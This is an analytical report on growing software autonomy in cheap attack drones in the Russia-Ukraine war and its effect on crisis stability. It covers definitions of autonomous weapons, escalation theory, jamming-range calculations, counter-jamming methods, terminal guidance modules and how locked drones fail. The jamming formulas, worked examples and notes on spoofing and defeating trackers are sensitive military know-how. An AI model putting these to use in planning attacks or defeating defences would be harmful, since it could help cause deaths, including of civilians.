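# Growing autonomy in cheap drones and its effect on crisis stability

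## What cheap drones, autonomy and crisis stability are

Cheap attack drones are uncrewed aircraft that carry explosives to a target for a small fraction of the price of a missile. Russia and Ukraine have launched them in very large numbers since the full-scale invasion of 2022. The early models flew by remote control or along a route their crews programmed before launch. Electronic warfare has since pushed makers to let onboard software control more of the flight and, on some models, choose the target. Crisis stability, a term from nuclear strategy, is the degree to which neither side in a crisis has a reason to attack first. Analysts disagree about whether drones that steer themselves, and the automated defences against them, reduce crisis stability.

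### Kinds of drone, and how many there are

A first-person view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft, usually with four rotors, that an operator flies while watching video from its camera through goggles. It costs a few hundred dollars, and its range depends heavily on the radio link. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, Molloy quotes a Ukrainian serviceman on the Mavic, a Chinese camera drone. He says it flies 3 km as sold, but with better antennas and signal boosters it can fly 15 km out and 15 km back, given luck and no electronic interference. Some crews extend the range by using one drone to carry another. The Russian Molniya, a fixed-wing drone, can carry a small FPV drone to a release point, where the smaller drone separates and flies on alone. Molloy attributes about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties to small drones of this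 general class.

The Iranian Shahed and its Russian version, the Geran, are one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on the target. They look like small propeller aeroplanes. Most published estimates give them a range of more than 1,000 km and a price in the tens of thousands of dollars, while a cruise missile costs a million or more. A loitering munition is a one-way attack drone that can circle over an area and wait for a target. Decoy drones such as the Russian Gerbera, often without a warhead, fly alongside the armed ones so that defenders waste ammunition or lose track of the armed drones. Naval drones are mostly small uncrewed boats packed with explosives.

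Ukraine's output of FPV drones has grown faster than that of almost any other weapon. By Molloy's count, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and more than 500 companies made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, a 900-fold rise. For 2026, Molloy gives only capacity, saying that industry could double its output if foreign funding holds and might reach 20 million drones a year. Those two estimates are hard to reconcile, because 20 million is more than four times the 2025 figure. Combat use also rose, from about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 to more than 200,000 a month in 2025. Because these numbers come from a country at war that is seeking money for its factories, they are best read as orders of magnitude.

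Fewer figures are available for Russia. Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that his forces had received more than 1.5 million drones of all kinds in 2024, but outsiders cannot check this claim. In the second half of 2025, Russia launched several thousand one-way attack drones and decoys at Ukraine each month, which gives a rough minimum for its production of long-range drones.

Very few of these drones carried much software at first. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* and found that Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024. That was about one for every 200 drones Ukraine built that year, when production reached nearly 2 million. The share matters because the same small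 fault rate would cause far more failures among several million drones than among a few thousand.

### What software can take over

Software can take over four separate functions in a drone, and a given drone may automate any combination of them. The common description of a drone as "autonomous" or not therefore leaves out which functions are automated.

Navigation means working out where the aircraft is and following a route. A Geran does this alone for hundreds of kilometres, normally with the help of satellite signals. Object recognition means labelling what the camera sees, such as a truck or a tank. A recognition program that only draws a box on the operator's screen leaves every decision to the operator. Terminal guidance is onboard steering toward an already chosen target in the last stretch of flight. The operator marks a truck, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it even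 if the operator loses the video. Target selection is the choice of which object to attack.

The length of a drone's unaided flight therefore tells us little about who chose the target. The basic Geran crosses half of Ukraine without an operator, but a person picks the coordinates before launch. An FPV drone may need a pilot for nine-tenths of its flight and still carry recognition and guidance software that could, with a small change, choose a target. Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid of June 2025 on airfields deep inside Russia, fell between these two cases. According to the July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators selected the final targets on their screens, and each drone had enough onboard software to adjust its path after losing the pilot's signal.

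Ukrainian firms sell these functions as separate modules that fit many different airframes. Each module is a compact chip with its own software and sometimes a camera. CSIS found that, around the end of 2024, the resulting systems typically did not carry out the whole sequence of finding, selecting and attacking a target. Reports of drones that do so date from early 2025.

### Who approves the strike

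The most widely quoted definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from the US Department of Defense's policy directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which defines it as a weapon system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Whether a weapon qualifies depends on who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. The directive sorts weapons into categories that roughly match the "loop" phrases common in academic and press debate.

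| Arrangement | What the person does | Category in the directive | Common phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Selects the target, or a specific group of targets, before the weapon attacks | Semi-autonomous | Human in the loop |
| Human supervision | Watches, and can stop an attack that the weapon has begun by itself | Operator-supervised autonomous | Human on the loop |
| Neither | Activates the weapon and takes no further part | Autonomous | Human out of the loop |

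Terminal guidance alone does not make a weapon autonomous in this sense. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank objects, time the shot and steer itself to the target, provided that an operator decides which target or group to attack. The group must be a particular one, such as a single formation of enemy tanks, so a drone with orders to hit any tank of a certain model counts as autonomous. Just Security describes a case that the wording does not settle. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is doubtful whether anyone has still selected those targets.

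The same aircraft can belong in different rows of the table. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, meaning it can run a whole mission while a person watches. Yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final call on each target, which is human approval. The difference depends on settings and orders, which a rival government could not see by looking at the airframe. Just Security cites the Israeli Harpy, which has been able to detect and attack radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s, as an example with neither approval nor supervision. Another example is the Russian V2U, which, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can select and attack targets with no operator involved.

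Other writers define autonomy differently, and some of the disagreement about whether autonomous weapons exist is about definitions. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) separates "automatic" defences, such as guns that fire at incoming missiles within tight preset limits, from "autonomous" weapons that roam in open and changing surroundings, though it places many systems in a grey area between the two. CSIS defines autonomy as the ability to accomplish goals in complex and unpredictable environments. By this much more demanding standard, it said that autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield in Ukraine. A Harpy meets the Pentagon's definition but would probably not meet CSIS's. This report uses the Pentagon's definition because it depends on whether a person picked the target, which is what matters in a crisis.

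The Pentagon's directive defines autonomous weapons but does not ban them. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the earlier edition neither prohibited such weapons nor required a human in the loop. The 2023 edition calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no fixed meaning. American policy is also changing. The White House has ordered a review of the directive, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes new targeting doctrine under which AI would start actions while people monitor.

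Supervision and approval both need a working link between the person and the weapon. The crew of an air-defence gun can stand beside it and switch it off, but an operator 15 km from a drone has only the radio or a cable. Jamming that stops the operator from approving an attack also stops them from vetoing one.

### Crisis stability

Thomas Schelling, the American economist who did most to shape the idea of crisis stability, explained it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a householder who comes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Even if neither wants to shoot, each knows that the other might shoot out of fear, and knows that the other knows this too, so both have a reason to fire first. Schelling concluded that a military balance is stable when neither side can, by striking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back, and that equality between the sides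 doesn't guarantee this. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he emphasized the "premium on haste", the advantage of moving first, because it gives a side that suspects an attack a reason to attack.

Officials later used the idea to judge weapons. Altmann and Sauer quote a 1985 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, that defines crisis stability as the degree to which the characteristics of strategic forces reduce the incentive to start using nuclear weapons in a crisis. A weapon is destabilising if it increases that incentive, especially the incentive to attack before there is time to gather reliable information. The office treated arms-race stability separately, as a question of whether one side's deployment provokes a larger one by the other.

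Crisis stability is a nuclear concept, and applying it to cheap drones, which are conventional weapons, takes some care. A Geran cannot disarm a nuclear power, but it can hit aircraft on the ground, radars or fuel depots. A government that expects to lose those in the first hour has a milder version of the householder's incentive to shoot first. The same concern appears in the preamble of the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which includes the aim of eliminating the capability for surprise attack. How strong the incentive becomes with drones has to be calculated separately.

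### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

A crisis can also worsen when nobody has any interest in striking first. Escalation is an increase in the intensity of a conflict or in the area it covers. An essay in The Forge, an Australian military journal, follows Schelling and the political scientist Richard Smoke in adding that an act of any size is escalatory if it crosses a limit that both sides had recognised. The loss of an uncrewed aircraft may look the same on radar as the loss of one with a pilot aboard, but only the second might cross such a limit.

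Deliberate escalation occurs when a government knowingly crosses the limit. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, and then chose to bomb the airbase the drone had flown from.

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not foresee how the act will affect the other side. Barry Posen, an American political scientist, developed the idea in the 1980s and in his 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation*. In one of his cases, NATO submarines hunt Soviet submarines during a conventional war and sink some that carry nuclear missiles. NATO is trying to protect its shipping, but Soviet leaders see the start of an attempt to disarm them.

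Accidental escalation starts with an event that no authority ordered. Suppose a one-way attack drone's navigation unit fails, the drone crosses a border and kills people in a town, and the neighbouring state fires back.

Real events do not always fit one category. In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* deliberately fired on what they took for an attacking fighter, but shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed all 290 people aboard. Washington called it an accident, while Iran's leaders, as The Forge recounts, treated it as a deliberate act. The side that is hit decides for itself whether the act was deliberate, and responds accordingly.

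### From jamming to a government's decision

The worry about cheap drones in a crisis concerns a chain of events that starts with jamming, which drowns a radio or satellite signal in noise and cuts the link between drone and operator. Software then takes over what the operator did. With fewer people involved, drones and the defences against them make errors that nobody catches, and react faster than anyone can check. Governments then have to decide, quickly and on poor information, whether an error was an attack.

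It is disputed whether jamming must lead to software and whether software must replace the operator's judgment. A drone can instead be controlled through a hair-thin optical fibre, which jammers cannot affect, and Molloy records makers turning to both fibre and onboard guidance. In the Ukrainian forces that CSIS studied, humans still made the decision to attack, while much of the rest was automated.

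It is even less clear whether errors then multiply. Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to raise the risk of escalation, but they also present the opposing argument that a machine, which has no fear or instinct to save itself, could hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. In response to the related claim that automation reduces mistakes, The Forge argues that the error rate is the wrong measure and that the number and severity of errors supervisors miss matter more.

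Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about how drones affect governments' behavior in a crisis. Erik Lin-Greenberg used wargames and surveys and found that governments tend to retaliate less severely for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft, which would make escalation less likely. Jonathan Panter warns of a moral hazard, in which commanders who put no crew at risk may take provocative steps they would otherwise avoid.

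## How jamming cuts a drone off from its operator

A drone can depend on three kinds of radio signal. The control link carries the operator's commands to the drone, the video link carries the camera picture back, and signals from navigation satellites let the drone work out its position. Few cheap drones use all three. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes six months as a foreign volunteer on a Ukrainian FPV team. The team's drones had no satellite receiver, compass or inertial sensors, so pilots found their way by landmarks and a navigator's spoken directions. A basic Geran uses only the satellite signals.

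### What a drone does when it loses a signal

Jamming works only on receivers. The control link's receiver is on the drone, so it gets closer to the defenders' jammers as the drone approaches. The video link's receiver is at the operator's ground station, which may be 10 km away behind a hill. GlobalSpec's *EW 102*, an extract from an electronic-warfare textbook, explains that a jammer's signal has to reach that receiver to disrupt the video. A small jammer in a trench can therefore block the operator's commands while the operator still sees the video.

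A drone's programming determines what it does after the control link fails. Laichter and Moroziuk (2026) visited a Ukrainian jamming unit near the Belarusian border for *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*. They report that some Russian drones fly on, while others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. The unit's commander, who goes by the call sign Secret, said his crews jam a drone of the second kind until it turns back, stop jamming until it comes forward again, and repeat this until it runs out of fuel. Simple FPV drones usually crash. If the pilot expects to lose the link near the ground, he can climb, point the drone at the target and hope that momentum carries it there, which Jajcay says is much less precise against something as small as a doorway.

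Secret's unit has also sent drones false commands while posing as the operator. One command told a drone to reconnect to its controller, so it dropped the real one, failed to find another and fell. This works only while the attacker can imitate the radio protocol. The head of the Ukrainian jammer maker Kvertus writes in Novyny.LIVE's *Hunting drones* that Russia keeps adding protection against this attack.

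Signals from navigation satellites, which orbit about 20,000 km up, are so faint on arrival that a modest jammer can drown them out over a wide area. A long-range drone then relies on inertial sensors, which estimate its position from its accelerations and turns, but the error grows during the flight. Spoofing, which sends the drone false signals, can do more harm because the receiver still reports a position. If the false signals place the drone 5 km east of its true position, the autopilot will steer it 5 km too far west, sometimes across a border. Attackers can plan routes around known jammers, as Russian crews did around Secret's position, but the detour uses fuel and shortens the drone's range.

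### How far a jammer reaches

Whether the control link survives depends on how much power arrives at the drone from the operator and how much from the jammer. In open air, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance it has travelled. Course slides in U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare* use this to derive the ratio of signal to jamming. Inverted, it gives the jamming-to-signal ratio, J/S:

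J/S = (jammer's power ÷ operator's power) × (operator's distance from the drone ÷ jammer's distance from the drone)²

Each power here includes antenna gain, which measures how strongly the antenna concentrates the signal toward the drone. The link fails when J/S, the ratio of jamming power to signal power, exceeds the limit the link can tolerate. That limit can be far above 1, because a receiver that shares a code with the transmitter can pick a weak signal out of much stronger noise. In one exercise in the slides, about a radio-guided missile, the limit is about 17.

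Suppose the operator is 10 km from the drone, the jammer has ten times the operator's power, and the link tolerates interference up to 100 times stronger than the signal. The link fails at the distance d from the jammer where 10 × (10 ÷ d)² = 100, which is about 3.2 km. Defenders usually place a jammer close to what they want to protect, so the operator loses contact with the drone on its final approach, when steering matters most. A drone flying at 100 km/h would still need almost two minutes to reach the jammer from there.

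The jammer needs four times the power to double this radius. The operator can halve the radius by halving the distance to the drone, but that means working closer to the enemy. The radius depends even more on how much jamming the link can tolerate. If the link failed as soon as the jamming matched the signal, the same jammer would break it from 32 km away, provided nothing stood between the jammer and the drone.

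Even a weak jammer can work at very short range. According to the May 2026 Euromaidan Press report *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*, Russia has mounted jammers on the rear of some Shahed-type drones to disrupt the Ukrainian interceptor drones that chase them. If an interceptor used the link in the example, a jammer with a hundredth of the operator's power would cut it at 100 metres. An American analyst judged the early results of the Russian jammers mixed.

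### Terrain and antennas

The square law assumes a clear path, which an FPV drone often lacks at the end of its flight. Jajcay's team operated up to 10 km from its targets and regularly lost contact as the drone descended among obstacles. Sometimes the team could not attack a target because it was behind a hill or tall building. Terrain can also help the attacker, since a ridge between the drone and the jammer blocks the jamming.

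Near the ground, signals fade faster even over flat land, because the reflection off the ground partly cancels the direct wave. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (Warrington, 2022) uses a formula for this case in which received power falls with the fourth power of distance. Applied to the worked example, with all antennas at the same height, it moves the point of failure from 3.2 km to 5.6 km. A real FPV drone starts high, where the square law is roughly right, and ends low, so its operator's signal weakens fastest during the dive. In this formula, raising the operator's antenna from 2 to 4 metres quadruples the received power.

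Warrington also calculates how close two radios must be to overcome jamming, which engineers call burn-through. In the calculation, the radios transmit at about 5 watts and start 3 km apart, with an 8-watt jammer 4 km from the receiver. At that distance, the jamming is about twice as strong as the signal, and the radios have to be within 2.5 km of each other to overcome it. If the jammer moves to 3 km from the receiver, they have to be within 1.9 km.

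A directional antenna concentrates power that an ordinary whip antenna would send in every direction. If the operator's antenna delivers ten times as much power toward the drone, the jammed radius in the example shrinks from 3.2 km to 1 km. A directional antenna on the jammer enlarges the radius, but its crew must know where to point it. The operator's directional antenna helps the video link less, because it must face the drone to receive the picture, and a jammer near the target lies in much the same direction.

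The drone's receiving antenna can also be more sensitive in some directions than others. RF Essentials' *How do I calculate the effective radiated power required* gives a fuller version of the formula, with separate terms for how well that antenna picks up the wanted signal and the jamming. Russia fits its Gerans with controlled reception pattern antennas, which reduce their sensitivity in the direction of a jammer. These suit satellite navigation because the satellites are overhead and most jammers are below. The antennas can block only a limited number of directions at once, so defenders can respond by using more jammers.

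### How many drones jamming brings down

The most detailed count comes from Jajcay, who kept statistics on his own team's flights in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. Russian jamming brought down the drone in 31 per cent of sorties. Ukrainian jammers that came on without warning accounted for about 3 per cent more, and interference from other drones for at least another 3 per cent. In 43 per cent of sorties, the drone hit its target and exploded.

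These figures describe one team in a sector with some of the heaviest fighting on the front, and he does not give the number of flights. They probably understate the effect of jamming, because they leave out missions the team refused when it knew jammers, bad weather or a technical fault would defeat the drone. With those missions included, the success rate falls to between 20 and 30 per cent. But some losses were avoidable, because commanders occasionally insisted on flights into areas where Russian jammers were almost certainly working.

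Other estimates do not separate jamming from other causes of loss. A Russian counter-drone unit, which had an obvious interest in a high number, told the newspaper Izvestia that 90 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones near Bakhmut failed to arrive. EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks* attributes this to electronic warfare in its headline, but its text also mentions distance and terrain. An early estimate by RUSI, a British defence institute, put Ukrainian losses from all causes at about 10,000 drones of all kinds a month. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”* reports this alongside RUSI's finding that Russia had at least one major jamming system for every 10 km of front.

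Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* relays an analysis by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, of Russian long-range drone attacks in October and November 2024. Ukrainian jamming reportedly caused 45 per cent of the Shahed-type drones and decoys to miss their intended targets. The figure is hard to interpret because a decoy may have served its purpose even if it missed its target.

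Guided rockets show a similar decline. The hit rate of GMLRS, an American satellite-guided rocket, fell from nearly 70 per cent in 2022 to around 30 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and was often about 8 per cent in 2025, according to Ukrainian military data in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Jamming was a significant cause, but Russian air defences also shot down more of the rockets.

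### Ways around jamming

Drone makers have several methods of countering jamming, and most of them keep the operator in control. The table shows each method applied to the worked example.

| Answer | Where the control link fails | Added cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping across ten times as much spectrum | 1 km from the jammer | A better radio at both ends | Defenders can add power and frequency bands |
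| Relay drone just outside the jammed zone | About 0.8 km from the jammer | A second drone and its crew | Defenders can shoot down or jam the relay |
| Satellite link | A ground jammer has much less effect | A terminal on every drone | The provider can switch it off |
| Fibre-optic cable | Only where the cable breaks | About double the drone's price for 10 km | Snags, weight and limited range |
| Autonomy | Still 3.2 km, but the drone flies on | A chip, a camera and software | No operator to correct mistakes |

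A frequency-hopping radio changes channel many times a second in a sequence shared only by the transmitter and receiver. SINCGARS, an American military radio described in U.S. Air Force Academy slides, changes channel 111 times a second. A jammer without the sequence has to spread its power over the whole band, which leaves little power on any one channel. Jajcay found that such radios were still rare on FPV drones in 2025. Most of the drones used unencrypted analogue signals, and as many as a dozen teams competed for a handful of frequencies.

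Drone crews can get part of the same benefit by moving to frequencies the enemy does not yet jam. Ihor Shutyi, an officer who commands a Ukrainian jamming company, describes the resulting race in Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works*. At the start of 2024, one jamming module around 900 MHz could protect a vehicle. By summer his crews needed four or five, and by autumn seven, which was more than a pickup truck's generator could power.

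Relays shorten the last radio hop and can carry the signal over hills. A mesh network makes every drone in a group a relay, so commands can still arrive if one path fails. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) cites Ukrainian radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov's report that Russian operators used a meshed group of Shaheds to attack a bus carrying miners on 1 February 2026, killing at least 12 people. The method needs many drones in the air at once, each with a modem, so it suits mass attacks better than single flights.

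Satellite links were the most effective radio-based way to counter jamming while Russia had access to them. Its forces began fitting Starlink terminals, made by the American company SpaceX, to Molniya drones in late 2025. By January 2026, they were steering drones into moving vehicles up to 100 km behind the front. A terminal exchanges signals with satellites overhead, so it needs no line of sight to the operator, and a jammer on the ground is poorly placed to interfere.

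On 1 February 2026, SpaceX restricted Starlink in Ukraine at Kyiv's request, and the government then allowed only registered terminals to connect. The Institute for the Study of War quotes a Ukrainian brigade spokesperson who saw fewer Russian FPV flights and assaults afterwards. A regional military spokesperson also reported fewer FPV strikes, but more glide bombs. One Ukrainian commander expected Russia to need about six months to find a substitute for Starlink.

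Ukraine is vulnerable to the same kind of decision. Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026) reported in October that restrictions on American satellite services had exposed Ukraine's dependence on them. An army that relies on a foreign satellite network can lose control of its drones in a crisis even without jamming.

A fibre-optic drone exchanges control signals and video with its operator through a cable that it unwinds as it flies, instead of by radio. Russia first used such drones in large numbers in its Kursk region in August 2024. According to Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, they can strike more than 30 km away, and one Ukrainian model reaches about 40 km. They can also land beside a road and wait for hours, because they have no radio transmitter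 to drain the battery. But they handle badly, and the cable can tangle if the pilot circles a target or doubles back. Several operators whom Jajcay met refused to use them.

Accounts differ on how far fibre-optic drones have replaced radio-controlled ones. The Kvertus chief executive wrote in January 2026 that they had not replaced radio-controlled FPV drones in 2025, citing the price, the heavy spool and the difficulty of flying in cities. His company sells equipment for use against radio-controlled drones, so he has a commercial interest in their continued use. By September, Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones made up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. Both accounts can be right, since they describe different periods and the later one covers a single force.

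An army can also destroy the jammers, which give away their position whenever they transmit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* lists electronic-warfare sites among the targets of Ukraine's 2026 strikes.

### When autonomy is the better answer

Within about 30 km of the front, a fibre-optic cable gives the operator a clear picture and full control until impact. If the cable's path is unobstructed and the unit can get enough cable, it has little reason to let software steer the drone. The case for autonomy is stronger beyond the cable's reach, in towns and woods where the cable would snag, and for any force that cannot rely on a satellite provider.

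Ukraine's recent purchases largely fit this pattern. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that terminal guidance became common on FPV drones in 2025 and spread in 2026 to fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones. These attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles (240 km) behind the front, much too far for a cable. Axe considers the jamming problem that Jajcay described largely solved, but he bases this on the technology's spread and apparent results, and gives no loss rates to compare with Jajcay's.

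A drone's autonomy can be limited to navigation. *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (Axe, 2026) describes larger one-way attack drones that Ukrainian special forces use, which carry a downward-looking camera. When satellite signals or the operator's link fail, the drone navigates by comparing the ground below with stored images. That is enough against a fixed target such as a fuel depot, and jamming need not change who decides on the strike.

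Moving targets are harder to hit when the link is jammed. In the worked example, the operator has to choose a truck before the drone comes within 3.2 km of the jammer. If the camera can make out the truck by then, terminal guidance can steer the drone to it after the link is lost. A jammer with ten times the power would cut the link at 10 km, probably before a cheap camera could show the truck. The drone would then arrive without a target chosen by a person, and its makers would have to accept a wasted flight or let the software choose one.

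## How a drone guides itself to a target a person has chosen

Armies had terminal guidance long before cheap drones. A soldier firing the American Javelin anti-tank missile, in service since 1996, marks a tank in the sight, and the missile then follows the tank's heat image by itself. A Javelin costs well over $100,000, while Ukrainian firms now sell a rougher version of the same function for less than $100.

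### From the mark to the impact

The pilot first flies the drone manually, like any other FPV drone, toward the area where a target is expected and searches the video feed. The pilot then marks a target and hands over control. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* describes a test in a field outside Kyiv, where the pilot selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. A red flash on the monitor confirmed the lock. The pilot let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car.

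After a person locks the drone onto a target, one program tracks the target while another flies the aircraft, according to CSIS, whose researchers saw a demonstration of a similar system. In principle, the tracking program searches each new video frame for the patch that best matches the target, and the flight program steers to keep that patch in the right part of the picture. If the target drifts left in the picture, the drone turns left. This cycle repeats many times a second and needs no radio link, because the camera and computer are both on board.

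A simple tracker follows a patch of pixels without identifying what it shows, so it would follow a shed as readily as a tank. Other trackers also compare the patch with vehicles from their training images, which can correct a pilot's careless mark. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, that if he sets a point 2 to 3 km away from a car during the approach, the system adjusts to the car. The correction helps when the picture is breaking up, but it also gives software a small part in choosing the target, because if two cars are near the mark, the software determines which one the drone hits.

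Russian forces intercepted the video of one such attack, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes it second by second. The drone loses its signal several times on the way in. At 56 seconds, the screen shows that the system is waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. Six seconds later, the label has changed from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone flies on without further input. The attack would not have happened if the link had failed permanently before the pilot confirmed the target.

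How often the pilot can lock onto a target before jamming cuts the link depends on the jammer. According to CSIS, the portable jammers that Russian troops place around valuable equipment reach 200 to 300 metres, so a lock from 500 metres away defeats them. A lock at that distance would not have helped in the previous section's example, where the link failed 3.2 km from the jammer. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, partly solves this problem by letting the pilot set the drone to hold its height, speed and direction through a jammed zone. The pilot can then look for a target if the picture returns on the far side.

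Onboard guidance also helps when nobody is jamming the signal. Operators told CSIS that the signal can lag by two to three seconds, and a truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres in that time. The pilot is therefore steering toward where the truck was, while onboard software works from a nearly current picture.

### What the modules cost and how many are flying

The best-documented module is The Fourth Law's TFL-1, which combines a camera with a small computer board and costs $50 to $100. Velhan, summarizing reporting by Le Monde in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, says that the module takes over from the operator for the last 400 to 500 metres and that about 20 brigades were using it. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reported in July that a newer pairing of the module with the Kolibri 10 Advance drone lets the operator mark a target, even a vehicle moving at 80 km/h,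 from up to 1,000 metres away.

The same article cites a Ukrainian report that factories fit TFL modules to tens of thousands of drones a month. Ukraine built about 375,000 FPV drones a month in 2025, so the share fitted with a module could be anywhere from one in 20 to one in four.

Other suppliers work on a similar scale. DroneXL (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation in January, counted more than 50,000 Underdog guidance modules and more than 30,000 systems from another maker, X-Drone. In July the American-German software company Auterion (2026) announced that deliveries to Ukraine of 50,000 Shrike FPV drones with its Skynode S guidance kit had begun. The German government is paying for them, according to Rozouvan (2026). The contract comes to about $2,050 per drone, which Resilience Media says includes ground stations and overheads. By contrast, a Ukrainian drone with a TFL-1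 was listed at about $448 in September 2025.

Delivery figures do not show how often pilots use the function. The Ukrainian defence ministry says hits with AI guidance rose tenfold between January and September 2026. *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, a report by the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET, repeats this claim but gives no starting number, so the number of hits cannot be worked out from it.

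Russia had a lock-on function earlier, on its Lancet loitering munition, whose screen showed a box around the target and the words "target locked". Breaking Defense reported an independent analyst's view that Russia had since switched the feature off, but it was apparently back by March 2025. *Forbes* (2025), Euromaidan Press' summary of an article by the journalist David Hambling, says that Lancet crews used lock-on in about a third of attacks and that its early problems seemed to be solved.

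### How a locked drone fails

A tracker needs the target to stand out from its background. The commander of a Ukrainian National Guard drone unit, who goes by Michael, told Hambling that his unit had tried the technology a couple of times with inconclusive results. It locked on only to targets that stood out clearly. He found summer conditions especially difficult, and the low-resolution cameras on most FPV drones added to the problem. Soldiers on foot are even harder to track. An engineer in a brigade that bought 100 TFL-1 modules told Le Monde that recognising them reliably without advanced optics was "extremely difficult".

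Smoke, dust, fog or a line of trees can hide the target completely, leaving the tracker with nothing to match. The drone can keep flying toward the place where the target should reappear, but the target won't be there if its driver brakes while hidden.

The drone may also find the wrong object when the picture clears. A tracker trained on the general appearance of trucks can lock onto a different truck, perhaps a civilian one. Even without smoke, a tracker that follows pixels can drift from a vehicle onto its shadow or a nearby wall, because each small error carries over into the next frame. A pilot with a working link would see the tracking box jump to another vehicle and could take back control.

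Armies also try to cause such errors. Euromaidan Press (2026) published a photograph of a Russian military vehicle painted with zebra-like stripes to disrupt AI-assisted targeting. CSIS gives differing accounts of how well such tricks work. In its summary, it credits AI software with countering decoys and camouflage, but in its chapter on target recognition, it lists inflatable tanks and false artillery among the most pressing problems for both algorithms and humans. Both could be true if developers keep retraining the software on recent images, which CSIS says they have to do.

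A drone can hit the right vehicle and still fail to destroy it. The VGI-9 steers to the target but cannot guarantee hitting a particular part of it, such as a tank's thin rear armour. While the link lasts, the pilot can correct the final approach with small movements of the stick, but once it drops, the pilot can no longer influence which part the drone hits.

An attack can become wrong even while the drone tracks its target perfectly. Soldiers may climb out of the truck being tracked with their hands up, or a bus full of civilians may stop beside it. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. A tracker cannot detect either condition. As the military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant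 communication*, the software compares the camera's pictures with stored examples and adjusts the steering, without understanding the situation as an operator does. Better tracking would not help, because the drone is already following the object the operator marked.

### Does guidance raise success from 15 to 75 per cent?

The most frequently repeated figure comes from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. CSIS bases this on interviews with several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies, who agreed on the numbers. They may be right, but CSIS doesn't describe a controlled test to confirm them. Such a test would randomly assign drones with and without autonomous navigation to pilots of similar skill, send them against similar targets under the same jamming,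 and count every launch.

Several other things could explain part of the rise. Elsewhere, CSIS gives a different baseline of 10 to 15 per cent for most missions by small FPV drones and 30 to 50 per cent for highly skilled pilots. If good pilots received the modules first, the comparison partly reflects their skill. Crews may also save the function for cars and motorcycles on open roads, where Michael expected it to work best. Some interviewees may have counted successes per launch and others per lock, and counting per lock would leave out every drone lost before it locked on to a target. Companies that sell guidance also have an interest in reporting high success rates.

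The upper figure appeared as a forecast before CSIS reported it as a result. In a 2024 Reuters report carried by the Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official said that most FPV units hit 30 to 50 per cent of their targets and new pilots as few as 10 per cent, and predicted hit rates of around 80 per cent with AI.

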